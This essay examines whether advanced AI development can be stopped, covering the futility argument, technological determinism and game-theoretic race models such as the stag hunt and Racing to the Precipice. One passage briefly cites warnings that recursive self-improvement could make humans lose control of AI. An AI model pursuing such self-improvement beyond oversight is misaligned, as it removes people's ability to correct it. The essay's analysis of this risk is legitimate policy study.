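# Can AI development be stopped, and is preventing AI risk futile if it cannot?

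## What does it mean to say that AI cannot be stopped?

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) and people who worry about it disagree about whether anyone could stop its most advanced forms from being built. Many accept the inevitability claim, that advanced AI will come whatever anyone does to stop it, because there is too much money in it and too many companies and countries want it. Those who accept this claim often also make the futility argument, that if nobody can stop the dangerous systems, trying to stop them is a waste of effort. They think the same people and money would do more good making AI safer, slowing it somewhat, or preparing society for it.

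Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made the claim plainly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". The recipe for powerful AI is so simple, he wrote, that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and raw computation. He argued that if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop when the prize is so large and there is no real means of enforcement.

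In 2023 an open letter asked for a pause on models larger than GPT-4, the OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT, and The Hill's *There's no such thing as pausing AI research* dismissed the idea as impractical. A looser version of the argument that AI cannot be stopped circulates outside the industry. Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* describes advocates who tell companies they will fall behind without AI, teachers that their students will be unable to compete, and governments that Russia and China are already investing in AI weapons.

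A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. In late 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, with Chinese developers some months behind. All of them depend on compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply for training and running models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter it, and nobody can withdraw it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems that then do the same, has raised the stakes. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, though people still directed the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might make humans more likely to lose control.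 It could also leave very little time to intervene. People disagree about how close it is, and Naam (2026) makes the sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

Written out, the futility argument has four steps:

1. No single actor can stop AI by abstaining.
2. No feasible coalition can stop everyone.
3. What nobody can stop for ever is not worth resisting.
4. So effort should move to mitigation (making the AI that arrives less harmful), to delay, or to resilience (society's ability to withstand the harm).

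Any one of these claims can be false while the rest are true, though people tend to accept or reject them all together.

### Where each step can give way

The claim that a lone abstainer cannot stop AI looks like the safest of the four, and for companies it probably is. But it assumes that rivals do their own work. In the comments on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), Larks pointed out that a follower may be copying the leader's models and smuggling in the leader's chips, so a pause by the leader would slow the follower too. Carl Shulman, another commenter, partly agreed but still expected the follower to catch up. Even if Larks is right and one leader could halt the field by stopping its own work, it might still be true that no *feasible* coalition can stop AI, because that leader may be the one party nobody can persuade.

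The opposite case, in which countries can do together what none can do alone, matters more. Shulman thinks that a slowdown by the United States alone would shrink its lead and so leave less slack for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. He also thinks that the American and Chinese governments could forbid their own companies to build AI that might overthrow those governments, and that an international deal to delay the most advanced systems is possible but far from assured. He compares this with nuclear weapons, where he favours treaties to cut arsenals but would oppose NATO scrapping its own weapons first. These views are consistent, because an arms treaty can be worth signing even when no party could achieve its aims alone.

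So the case against a coalition needs its own evidence, and Amodei's evidence is the lack of enforcement. That is a claim about verification, meaning how parties to an agreement can check that the others are keeping it. His own account of how powerful AI is made weakens this claim somewhat. If powerful AI comes from data and raw computation, then whoever controls the chips has some control over its development, and in the same essay he proposes denying chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies.

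Saying that AI "cannot" be stopped can also blur the difference between being unable to stop and not wanting to. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Sharpe, denied that the companies would each like to slow down but don't dare. He argued that an AI that destroyed the world would also kill its builders, so a company that presses on is acting on its own estimate of risk and reward. If he is right, AI is going ahead because enough people want it to, and they could change their minds if the evidence changed.

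Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, criticized the idea that a temporary obstacle is worthless. She suspected that people who hold it treat any force above zero as infinitely strong, as in "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time", though she allowed that this might be unfair. She noted that a one-year delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and only a small fraction of them has to go to something useful for the delay to be worthwhile.

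Amodei no longer fits this argument, if he ever did, because he thinks AI cannot be stopped but wants to slow it anyway. In January 2026 he saw room for only "a slight moderation" in the pace. By September he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), one of that year's calls for a slowdown. Yet *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable".

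Not every delay is worthwhile. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. But anyone who lists delay among the better uses of effort can't also claim that only a permanent stop counts, so the argument in its usual form contradicts itself. A defender can repair it by dropping delay from the list, or by claiming only that aiming for a permanent stop is a waste, whatever the value of temporary ones.

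Finally, even if prevention is hopeless, effort should go elsewhere only if it would do more good there. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* applies the futility argument to alignment, citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that the problem of controlling a superintelligent AI has no solution. That is a very strong conclusion to draw from the difficulty of predicting what AI systems will do, but anyone who believed it would gain nothing by moving from prevention to alignment. Grace's milder complaint was that people who respond to enormous difficulties in alignment with enormous effort apply a double standard when they give up on coordination at the first obstacle.

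Believing that AI cannot be stopped may also help make it true. Connor Leahy and Gabe describe investors, politicians and AI safety researchers who say that a stop would be great but infeasible, and so publicly support only what they think is feasible. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in a comment on Sharpe's essay that calling a moratorium unrealistic makes it more so. Shulman replied that campaigners should also ask what happens if they fail. A goal that makes failure much worse and success only slightly more likely is a bad bet. This seems a better reason to shift effort than the futility argument, because it can hold even if stopping AI is possible.

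### Five senses of "inevitable"

In its weakest sense, the claim that AI cannot be stopped means that it will be developed eventually. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a version of this in 2014 as his technological completion conjecture, which Grace quotes. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture gives no date, and it assumes that this effort will continue, which is the very thing in dispute. Amodei makes a similar claim when he says that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, or arguably from the control of fire. His claim also leaves open whether it had to come in this decade or in the next century.

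Even if a technology is bound to arrive eventually, the claim that it will arrive soon needs separate evidence. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but according to Grace, nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin may have been bound to come, but the eleven-year delay was not inevitable.

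The claim can also mean that AI cannot be stopped from developing *in this form*. The start-up Mechanize has argued in an essay that technology follows a largely fixed course, but many people who expect powerful AI think its shape is open. Sharpe borrows the physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposal to build systems that have one, or perhaps two, of the properties of autonomy, generality and high intelligence, but not all three. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. That is compatible with much of what Amodei says, since a law can change what companies build without stopping them from building.

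The last two senses concern who refuses to develop it. AI may be inevitable *against one actor's refusal* but not *against coordinated refusal*. Most everyday evidence that AI cannot be stopped supports only the first sense, such as when a rival hires the engineers who quit or releases the product that a cautious company held back.

### What is there to prevent?

"Stopping AI" can mean ending all progress in the field, which hardly anyone proposes. It can also mean keeping anyone from building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), blocking one dangerous capability, or keeping an existing capability from spreading. Some of these are far harder than others. A student with a rented computer can contribute to general AI progress, and no government could plausibly police every such student, but a project that needs vast data centres is much easier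 to find.

Amodei calls stopping AI infeasible, but in the same essay he asks for legislation with speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". This would be *prevention*, which means making sure that nobody builds a particular dangerous kind of system.

*Nonproliferation* starts later, once a dangerous capability exists, and aims to keep it from reaching more actors. For example, a company might protect the weights of a model with strong hacking skills from theft. *Delay* makes a system arrive later than it otherwise would. It can be a temporary halt (a pause), like the one proposed in the 2023 letter, or a slower rate of development (pacing), which Amodei supports when he says companies should keep training models but take adequate time to make them safe. Export controls on chips can serve both aims, since they may keep a capability from a rival altogether or, as Amodei expected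 in January, hold the rival back for a few years.

*Mitigation* means making the AI that people do build less likely to do harm, through alignment, testing, security and safeguards. An example is training a chatbot to refuse to help with biological weapons, then hiring experts to try to trick it. *Resilience* is a society's ability to withstand harm from AI and recover from it, and adaptation is the work of building that ability. A hospital is resilient if it can keep treating patients after an AI-run cyberattack has taken down its computers. Much of this work has to happen during the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available.

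In climate policy, "mitigation" means cutting greenhouse-gas emissions, which stops the problem at its source and so is closer to what "prevention" means for AI. Writers on AI also use these terms inconsistently. When Amodei writes that "risk prevention" needs time to keep up with capabilities, he means alignment and safeguards, which are mitigation. Because of this inconsistency, two people can agree that prevention should come first and still want opposite things.

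### Hirschman's futility thesis

Arguments of this kind are much older than computers. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that grew into his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) looked at what opponents had said against civil rights, then wider voting rights, then the welfare state. He found the same few objections each time. The perversity thesis is that a reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect. The jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger some earlier achievement. The futility thesis is that it will fail, because any change is cosmetic and the "deep" structures of society stay as they were.

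Hirschman's conservatives and believers in inevitable AI both hold that deliberate action makes no difference, but for opposite reasons. The conservatives thought society too inert to move, whereas the believers think the technology has too much momentum to halt. The AI argument is closer to one Hirschman found among progressives, which Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, describes as "the futility of seeking to impede the march of history".

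Hirschman also noticed that it is hard to argue both that a measure will have no effect and that it will backfire, so different critics usually make the two arguments. In debates about AI, the same person often makes both. The warning that a halt by democracies would hand the lead to autocracies presupposes that the halt would change a great deal. Shulman's objection to a unilateral pause is also that it would backfire. The distinction matters because the two arguments call for different answers and because, as Dunn observed, the claim that an attractive action will achieve nothing is a much weaker reason to refrain than the claim that it will do harm.

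Recognising this pattern in an argument does not refute it. Dunn thought that such arguments are easy to misapply but sometimes carry extremely urgent warnings, so each has to be judged on its own facts. A university that gave up AI research in 2026 would not noticeably change when superintelligence arrives, and telling its governing board so would not be a fallacy. Telling the governments of the United States and China the same thing is much harder to justify, because between them they have legal authority over nearly every company at the frontier.

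## Does technology follow a path that nobody can change?

The legal authority of the American and Chinese governments would matter little if technology followed its own course. The view that it does is called technological determinism, a label that critics use more often than believers. It covers two claims that people often confuse. The first is that technology shapes society, so that steam engines bring factories, and factories bring industrial capitalists. The second is that technical change depends little on what society wants. A historian can believe that steam engines remade Britain and still think that Britain might have gone without them for another century. Only the second claim would support the argument that AI cannot be stopped.

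### The tech tree

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the boldest recent case that technology follows a path nobody can change. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least to a first approximation, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the stream, but "these actions will only delay the inevitable". They also say the tech tree is "discovered, not forged", because inventions depend on earlier inventions. For example, nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses.

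Part of their evidence is that several people often invent the same thing at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to extract aluminium by passing a current through its oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. The rest of their evidence is that isolated societies arrive at similar inventions and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, currency, the number zero and tax officials.

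None of this explains why people adopt what they are able to invent, so the essay adds an argument from incentives. Barnett and colleagues claim that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. Countries could restrict nuclear power without giving up much, because coal and gas also generate electricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning seems to be an exception, but they reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage.

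They think AI fits this rule better than anything before it, because a machine could in principle perform any task. Someone using a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that helps them, and that a country that refuses it will fall far behind. In the essay, which ends with a job advertisement, they say they would rather hasten this AI because someone will build it anyway.

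Shortly before that, they say that delaying a technology or regulating its use "may be possible", and that only giving it up altogether seems beyond our ability. This is a large concession, because most people who want to slow AI would be content with a long enough delay.

### Older versions of the argument

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked in the title of a paper whether inventions are inevitable. They compiled a list of some 150 discoveries and inventions that people had made independently of one another. According to *Social Change*, a review of Ogburn's theory, he held that the existing culture makes an invention inevitable by supplying the materials and concepts an inventor draws on. The sociologist Robert Merton later called such cases "multiples". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he noted that scholars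 had kept rediscovering the idea of multiples for centuries without developing it much.

Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's 1961 proposal that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that more than one person makes them independently, and that those made only once need special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that much of what the chemist Henry Cavendish found was still unknown after his death, and that other people found it again.

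The lists don't explain why inventions should come in one order. The best source on that is still *Do Machines Make History?* by the economist Heilbroner (1967). He believed the steam mill follows the hand mill because technology can advance along only one main path. His evidence was simultaneous invention, the lack of leaps (nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700), and scientists' willingness to predict capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead.

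Heilbroner also gave reasons for the pattern. A society can build a technology only if it has the necessary knowledge and its workshops can make the parts. Hero of Alexandria made a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but an engine that does useful work needs large iron cylinders cast to a tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Many other industries also have to be ready, which takes specialised trades and a large stock of capital. He claimed only that these constraints made a fixed sequence plausible enough to investigate.

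His constraints are real, but they limit only how early a technology can come. Nobody could have trained a large language model before there were fast chips, but having the chips doesn't mean somebody must train one. A working device can go unused for a very long time, as Hero's toy did.

### What simultaneous invention can prove

Suppose that twenty teams are working on a problem, and that each independently has a one-in-ten chance of solving it within five years. With n teams and a chance p for each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which here is about 88%. If one team gives up, the chance falls only to 86%. The lists of multiples support the conclusion that one team's withdrawal makes little difference, so a single company is unlikely to stop AI by abstaining.

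If seventeen of the twenty teams give up, though, the overall chance falls to 27%. If all twenty carry on but lose an input they all need, so that each has a one-in-a-hundred chance, the overall chance falls to 18%. The numbers are invented, but the difference doesn't depend on them. If either Hall or Héroult had dropped out, the other would still have made aluminium, but neither could have made any without electric current.

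Merton worried about funding agencies that wanted to save money by paying only one group to work on each problem. He warned that the inevitability of a discovery "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Nobody knows how many scientists, or of what ability, have to work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. If too few work on it, he wrote, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. Merton was warning people who wanted discoveries, but his argument also suggests that people who want to prevent one might delay it by reducing the number of scientists working on it.

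The most telling example in the Mechanize essay is GPT-4. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. They take the short gap as a sign that technologies appear almost by themselves once the prerequisites are there. But if compute set the date, anyone able to withhold it could have delayed GPT-4. They even base their estimate on the revenue of a single company, the chip designer Nvidia. A list of inventions can't show whether anyone could withhold the chips, or for how long before developers found a way round, because that depends on supply chains and politics.

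The same arithmetic also supports Mechanize in one respect. An 18% chance every five years adds up to about 87% over fifty years, if nothing else changes. Withholding the input from everyone then leads to almost the same result as before but takes ten times as long, which Barnett and colleagues would call only a delay.

The historical sample has problems too. Merton pointed out that we usually know who made a discovery but seldom know how many others worked on the problem and failed. Abandoned projects leave fewer records than successful ones. A forgotten finding like those of Cavendish enters the list of multiples only after someone makes it again, so findings that nobody remade are mostly missing. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a scientist who reads that a rival got there first may decide not to publish, and the near-multiple is then recorded as one person's work.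 It is hard to know which bias is larger, so the share of inventions on such lists is weak evidence of the share of possible inventions that were bound to happen.

The evidence from isolated societies is weaker still. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI start-up Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. He rejects the usual explanation that they had no suitable animals, since people can push handcarts, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs. He adds that Greeks of the second century BC built a geared astronomical calculator, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. By 1519, when Cortés landed in Mexico, people in Eurasia had been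 using carts for some five thousand years. A gap that long counts against the claim that societies follow the same technological path in roughly the same order.

A determinist can answer that Mexico City is full of cars today. Drago calls this answer unfalsifiable because it allows any delay. It also shifts from independent invention to a different mechanism, conquest, since carts reached Mexico when the Spanish brought them after conquering it.

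### Selection by competition

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe described how competition could produce a fixed path without anyone intending it, a theory he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies and companies try out different technologies and different ways of organising themselves around them. Some of these make their users richer or stronger. Those users then conquer their rivals or drive them out of business, or the rivals copy them to survive. Eventually, the technologies still in use are the ones that helped their users compete, even if most people would have preferred others.

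Dafoe thought that determinists and their critics could both be right, depending mostly on the scale they study. Someone who studies a single laboratory for a year will see people arguing over designs and budgets, and any of those arguments might have gone the other way. But a study of all the world's states over three centuries may find that the choices that weakened a state have largely disappeared. He treated competition as a special case of a wider theory of selection that also includes other social pressures.

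This is a much better argument than the one from multiple discovery. It explains why the Aztecs could do without carts while none of their neighbours had any, and why that changed when the Spanish landed. It also explains why states have competed harder over nuclear weapons than over cloning.

But competitive selection fixes technology's path only if no common rule restrains the rivals, the advantage arrives soon enough to decide the contest, and those who abstain actually lose. Whether AI companies and governments are now in such a contest is a question for the game models. Selection also favours whatever gives a competitive advantage, whether or not it is good for people. A technology that gives its users an edge for ten years and then ruins everybody would be selected for during those ten years. So accepting Dafoe's mechanism in full gives no reason to share Mechanize's conclusion that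 we should be glad.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection to the Mechanize essay. He granted that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but he thought it was becoming more so, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could steer technological development. In 1967 Heilbroner had similarly called determinism the problem of a particular epoch, in which people have unleashed the forces of technical change while the means of controlling them are "still rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than existed then. Neither of them shows that this control will come in time. If they are right, though, technology follows its own path because people lack the means to control it, and people can develop those means.

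### Who decides what gets built

Historians and sociologists who study the social shaping of technology look at the choices that Dafoe's long view leaves out. Heilbroner, though a determinist, gave a good example of a multiple discovery that did little to determine whether a technology was adopted. Inventors introduced interchangeable parts in France and then independently in England, but the system failed to catch on in either country because neither the government nor the market had much use for it. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions.

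The political theorist Langdon Winner asked who gains when people treat technology's outcomes as natural. One of his examples was the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed along with tomatoes tough enough to survive it. Only large farms could afford the machine, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner objected that a public university had decided who would farm and that hardly anyone had noticed it was a decision, though he didn't suggest that anyone had plotted against small farmers. Dotson (2015) credits Winner with the first analysis of the politics of determinism and applies it to "permissionless innovation", the doctrine that inventors should not need permission to release things.

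Drago calls the Mechanize view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. He thinks the view attracts people because it leaves nobody to blame. He also mocks believers for recruiting for a future they call certain, as Calvin and Marx did. This mockery is the weakest part of his reply, because people can consistently think that something is bound to happen and still work to make it happen sooner, which Barnett and colleagues openly want.

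Drago argues more convincingly that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. This is usually called differential technological development, and it means working on a protective technology before the dangerous one matures, such as cyberdefence before cyberattack. His main example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power now compete with fossil fuels on cost because governments and investors funded them for years when they didn't. Barnett and colleagues had said that restraint is easy where a substitute exists, and Drago's example suggests that people can partly control whether one exists.

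How far this applies to AI depends on whether the substitute does the same job. Solar panels and coal plants both supply electricity, and customers can't tell the difference. Drago hopes that AI that helps people with their work can compete with AI that replaces them, helped by faster feedback from more customers. Barnett and colleagues think the person working with the AI will always be the bottleneck. Drago calls both systems "extraordinarily speculative" and doesn't guarantee that the one he favors will win.

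He also argues that today's AI industry is itself the result of people steering technology. Google published the research behind the transformer, the design that modern language models use, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors. If he is right, a few people brought powerful AI forward by years or even decades, so its timing was not fixed. But delaying a technology is harder than speeding it up, because one generous donor can bring it forward alone, while delaying it requires somebody to restrain every developer who could do the work or control an input that all of them need.

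### Whether, when and in what form

In *The Future of Humanity* and other works, Bostrom proposes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that every possible technology will eventually be developed unless development efforts cease. That exception covers only a general halt to research. The conjecture therefore implies that people will never continue science indefinitely while permanently leaving one possible technology undeveloped, which supporters of a ban on superintelligence dispute.

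In an exchange on the discussion site LessWrong, Ilija Lichkovski argued against Mechanize that influence over history follows a power law, meaning that a few people at a few moments have most of the effect. He cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. He also noted that Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but that it became widespread in Europe, where a printer needed far fewer characters. A colleague, senyakk, replied in *Human agency at stake* that all these scripts have since converged on digital type. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but nobody used one in combat for almost two centuries because the supporting technology was missing. In senyakk's view, chance determines how long such detours last but not where technology ends up, which leaves people to decide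 where and how fast to deploy it, and for whose benefit.

The two of them disagree less than it seems. Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war and a collapse that would have stopped research, but he didn't change which machines people can invent. His case therefore bears more on the proviso in Bostrom's conjecture than on the tech tree. senyakk calls automation inevitable but leaves its timing and ownership open. Automation could be inevitable and still arrive two centuries later, and that delay would matter a great deal to the people who lived through it.

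*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, takes up Mechanize's metaphor of water running downhill. It points out that much water sits in lakes and glaciers high above the sea, and that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. It also argues that the route matters as well as the destination. The writer thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. The writer doesn't want the United States to stop AI on its own, and thinks people die when something like self-driving cars is delayed. But the writer also thinks that speeding up leaves society less time to prepare, and that people who choose to do it shouldn't pose as "innocent agents of gravity".

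A path can also become fixed because somebody chose it. *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism* (Héder, 2021) describes technological lock-in, in which a small number of actors force later generations onto a particular trajectory. Héder thinks that digital technology makes this easier, because copying it costs almost nothing, and that AI takes it further, because it can be both software and an autonomous agent. Open-weight models are a plain example, because developers can choose whether to publish a model but cannot undo its publication.

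## Are companies and states forced to race?

Many people think that whoever holds back on AI will lose, and that nobody can get all the rivals to hold back together. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues against this view and quotes two people who hold it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control deal on superintelligence looked extremely unstable, because a country could easily break out of it and would gain so much by doing so. Hunter Ash wrote in 2026, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

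People who argue like this usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed it in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, which makes betrayal a "dominant strategy". So both betray, and both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. Even if they had promised each other silence beforehand, each would still do better by breaking the promise.

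The stag hunt looks similar but has different incentives. Two hunters can bring down a stag if they cooperate, or each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag alone catches nothing, so each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will and to chase rabbits otherwise. The game has two Nash equilibria (outcomes in which no player can do better by changing course alone), and both hunters prefer the one with the stag. They may still end up chasing rabbits, because each has to trust the other to turn up, but a hunter who does trust the other has no reason to cheat.

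### A worked example

Suppose two rivals, A and B, can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Using invented figures, winning alone is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and if both hold back each gets 60. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 500. Let p be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe.

A lone racer gains 100 with probability 1 − p and loses 500 with probability p, for an expected payoff of 100 − 600p. The rival who held back expects −500p, because the catastrophe hits everyone. If both race, each expects 50 − 550p, assuming for now that the risk stays at p and each has an even chance of winning.

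With p at 2%, the payoffs are as follows, A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 60, 60 | −10, 88 |
| **A races** | 88, −10 | 39, 39 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. If B holds back, A gets 88 by racing instead of 60, and if B races too, A gets 39 instead of −10. The same goes for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 39 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding back.

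With p at 10%, the table changes:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 60, 60 | −50, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, −50 | −5, −5 |

If B holds back, A now gets 60 by holding back too and only 40 by racing ahead. If B races, A still does better by racing, getting −5 instead of −50. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt. It becomes one when the risk, p, rises above about 6.7%, the point where A's payoff from racing ahead, 100 − 600p, equals 60.

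Even in a stag hunt, both sides may race if neither is sure enough that the other will hold back. At a 7% risk, just above the switch, A should hold back only if B is at least 96% likely to do so too. That threshold falls to 69% at a 10% risk and to about one in three at 20%. The more dangerous both sides think the race is, the less reliable their checks on each other need to be.

A second racer may also add to the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that when developers hurry, safety researchers get less time with AI systems at each level of capability. Suppose a lone racer runs a 10% risk and a second racer raises it above about 18%. If the rival races, racing too is then worth less than the −50 expected from holding back, and holding back is best whatever the rival does. At a joint risk of 20%, two racers would each expect −60.

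The LessWrong post derives a general rule for when the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If W is the value of winning and D is the loss from doom, both measured against an outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence, the change happens once the chance of doom passes W/(W + D). The threshold is therefore 10% for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad. Ash had claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, but that is true only if doom is no worse than winning is good. One commenter raised a real difficulty. A leader who hopes AI will save him from dying of old age may value winning enormously.

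This rule doesn't include the harm from losing, because a player tempted to break a mutual halt compares winning with halting. The harm from losing affects how much the players must trust each other to halt. If that harm is 100 in the example above, with p at 10%, holding back is still the best reply to holding back, but A has to be 82% sure that B will hold back, instead of 69%. So fear of a rival's victory is a good reason to insist on inspections, but a much weaker reason to think agreement is impossible.

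### The race to the precipice

In the tables, each rival has only two options, but real developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of that choice. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

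A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. The higher the parameter µ, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can gain by skipping precautions.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and taking the win from a rival is worth se. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

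Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same, but e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Same as first row, but µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
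| Same as first row, but five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk always falls when there is less enmity between teams or when the technology rewards skill over recklessness. More teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take chances and the winner among five is seldom weak.

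The three researchers were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak cuts precautions to stay in contention. When all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' can't react to either, so they settle on a moderate level of care.

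These percentages are results from the model, not estimates of how likely an AI disaster is. The model also leaves out much of the current debate. In the model, every team has to race, nobody can propose a halt, and each team chooses once, without seeing what the others do. A disaster also can't be worse than losing to the most hated rival. Because the model assumes a race and is used only to calculate how reckless it will be, it is poor evidence that anyone has to enter one.

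### Models that allow restraint

Later models drop some of these assumptions. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thought in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x, below one half, of arriving first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20 and x is 20%, then any shared loss above 24 makes mutual restraint stable.

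They also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Repetition normally helps cooperation, because a country that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. But AGI ends the game, so the punishment may never come. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI probably won't arrive in the current round and when steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. If that is right, an agreement gets harder to keep as the countries come to think AGI is near.

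In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of it, both face some risk per unit of time of a disaster that ends their profits for good. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The results depend on the effective hazard λ, a single figure for how dangerous it is to start racing from the point where safety has kept up:

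- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint isn't.
- If λ lies between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing isn't.

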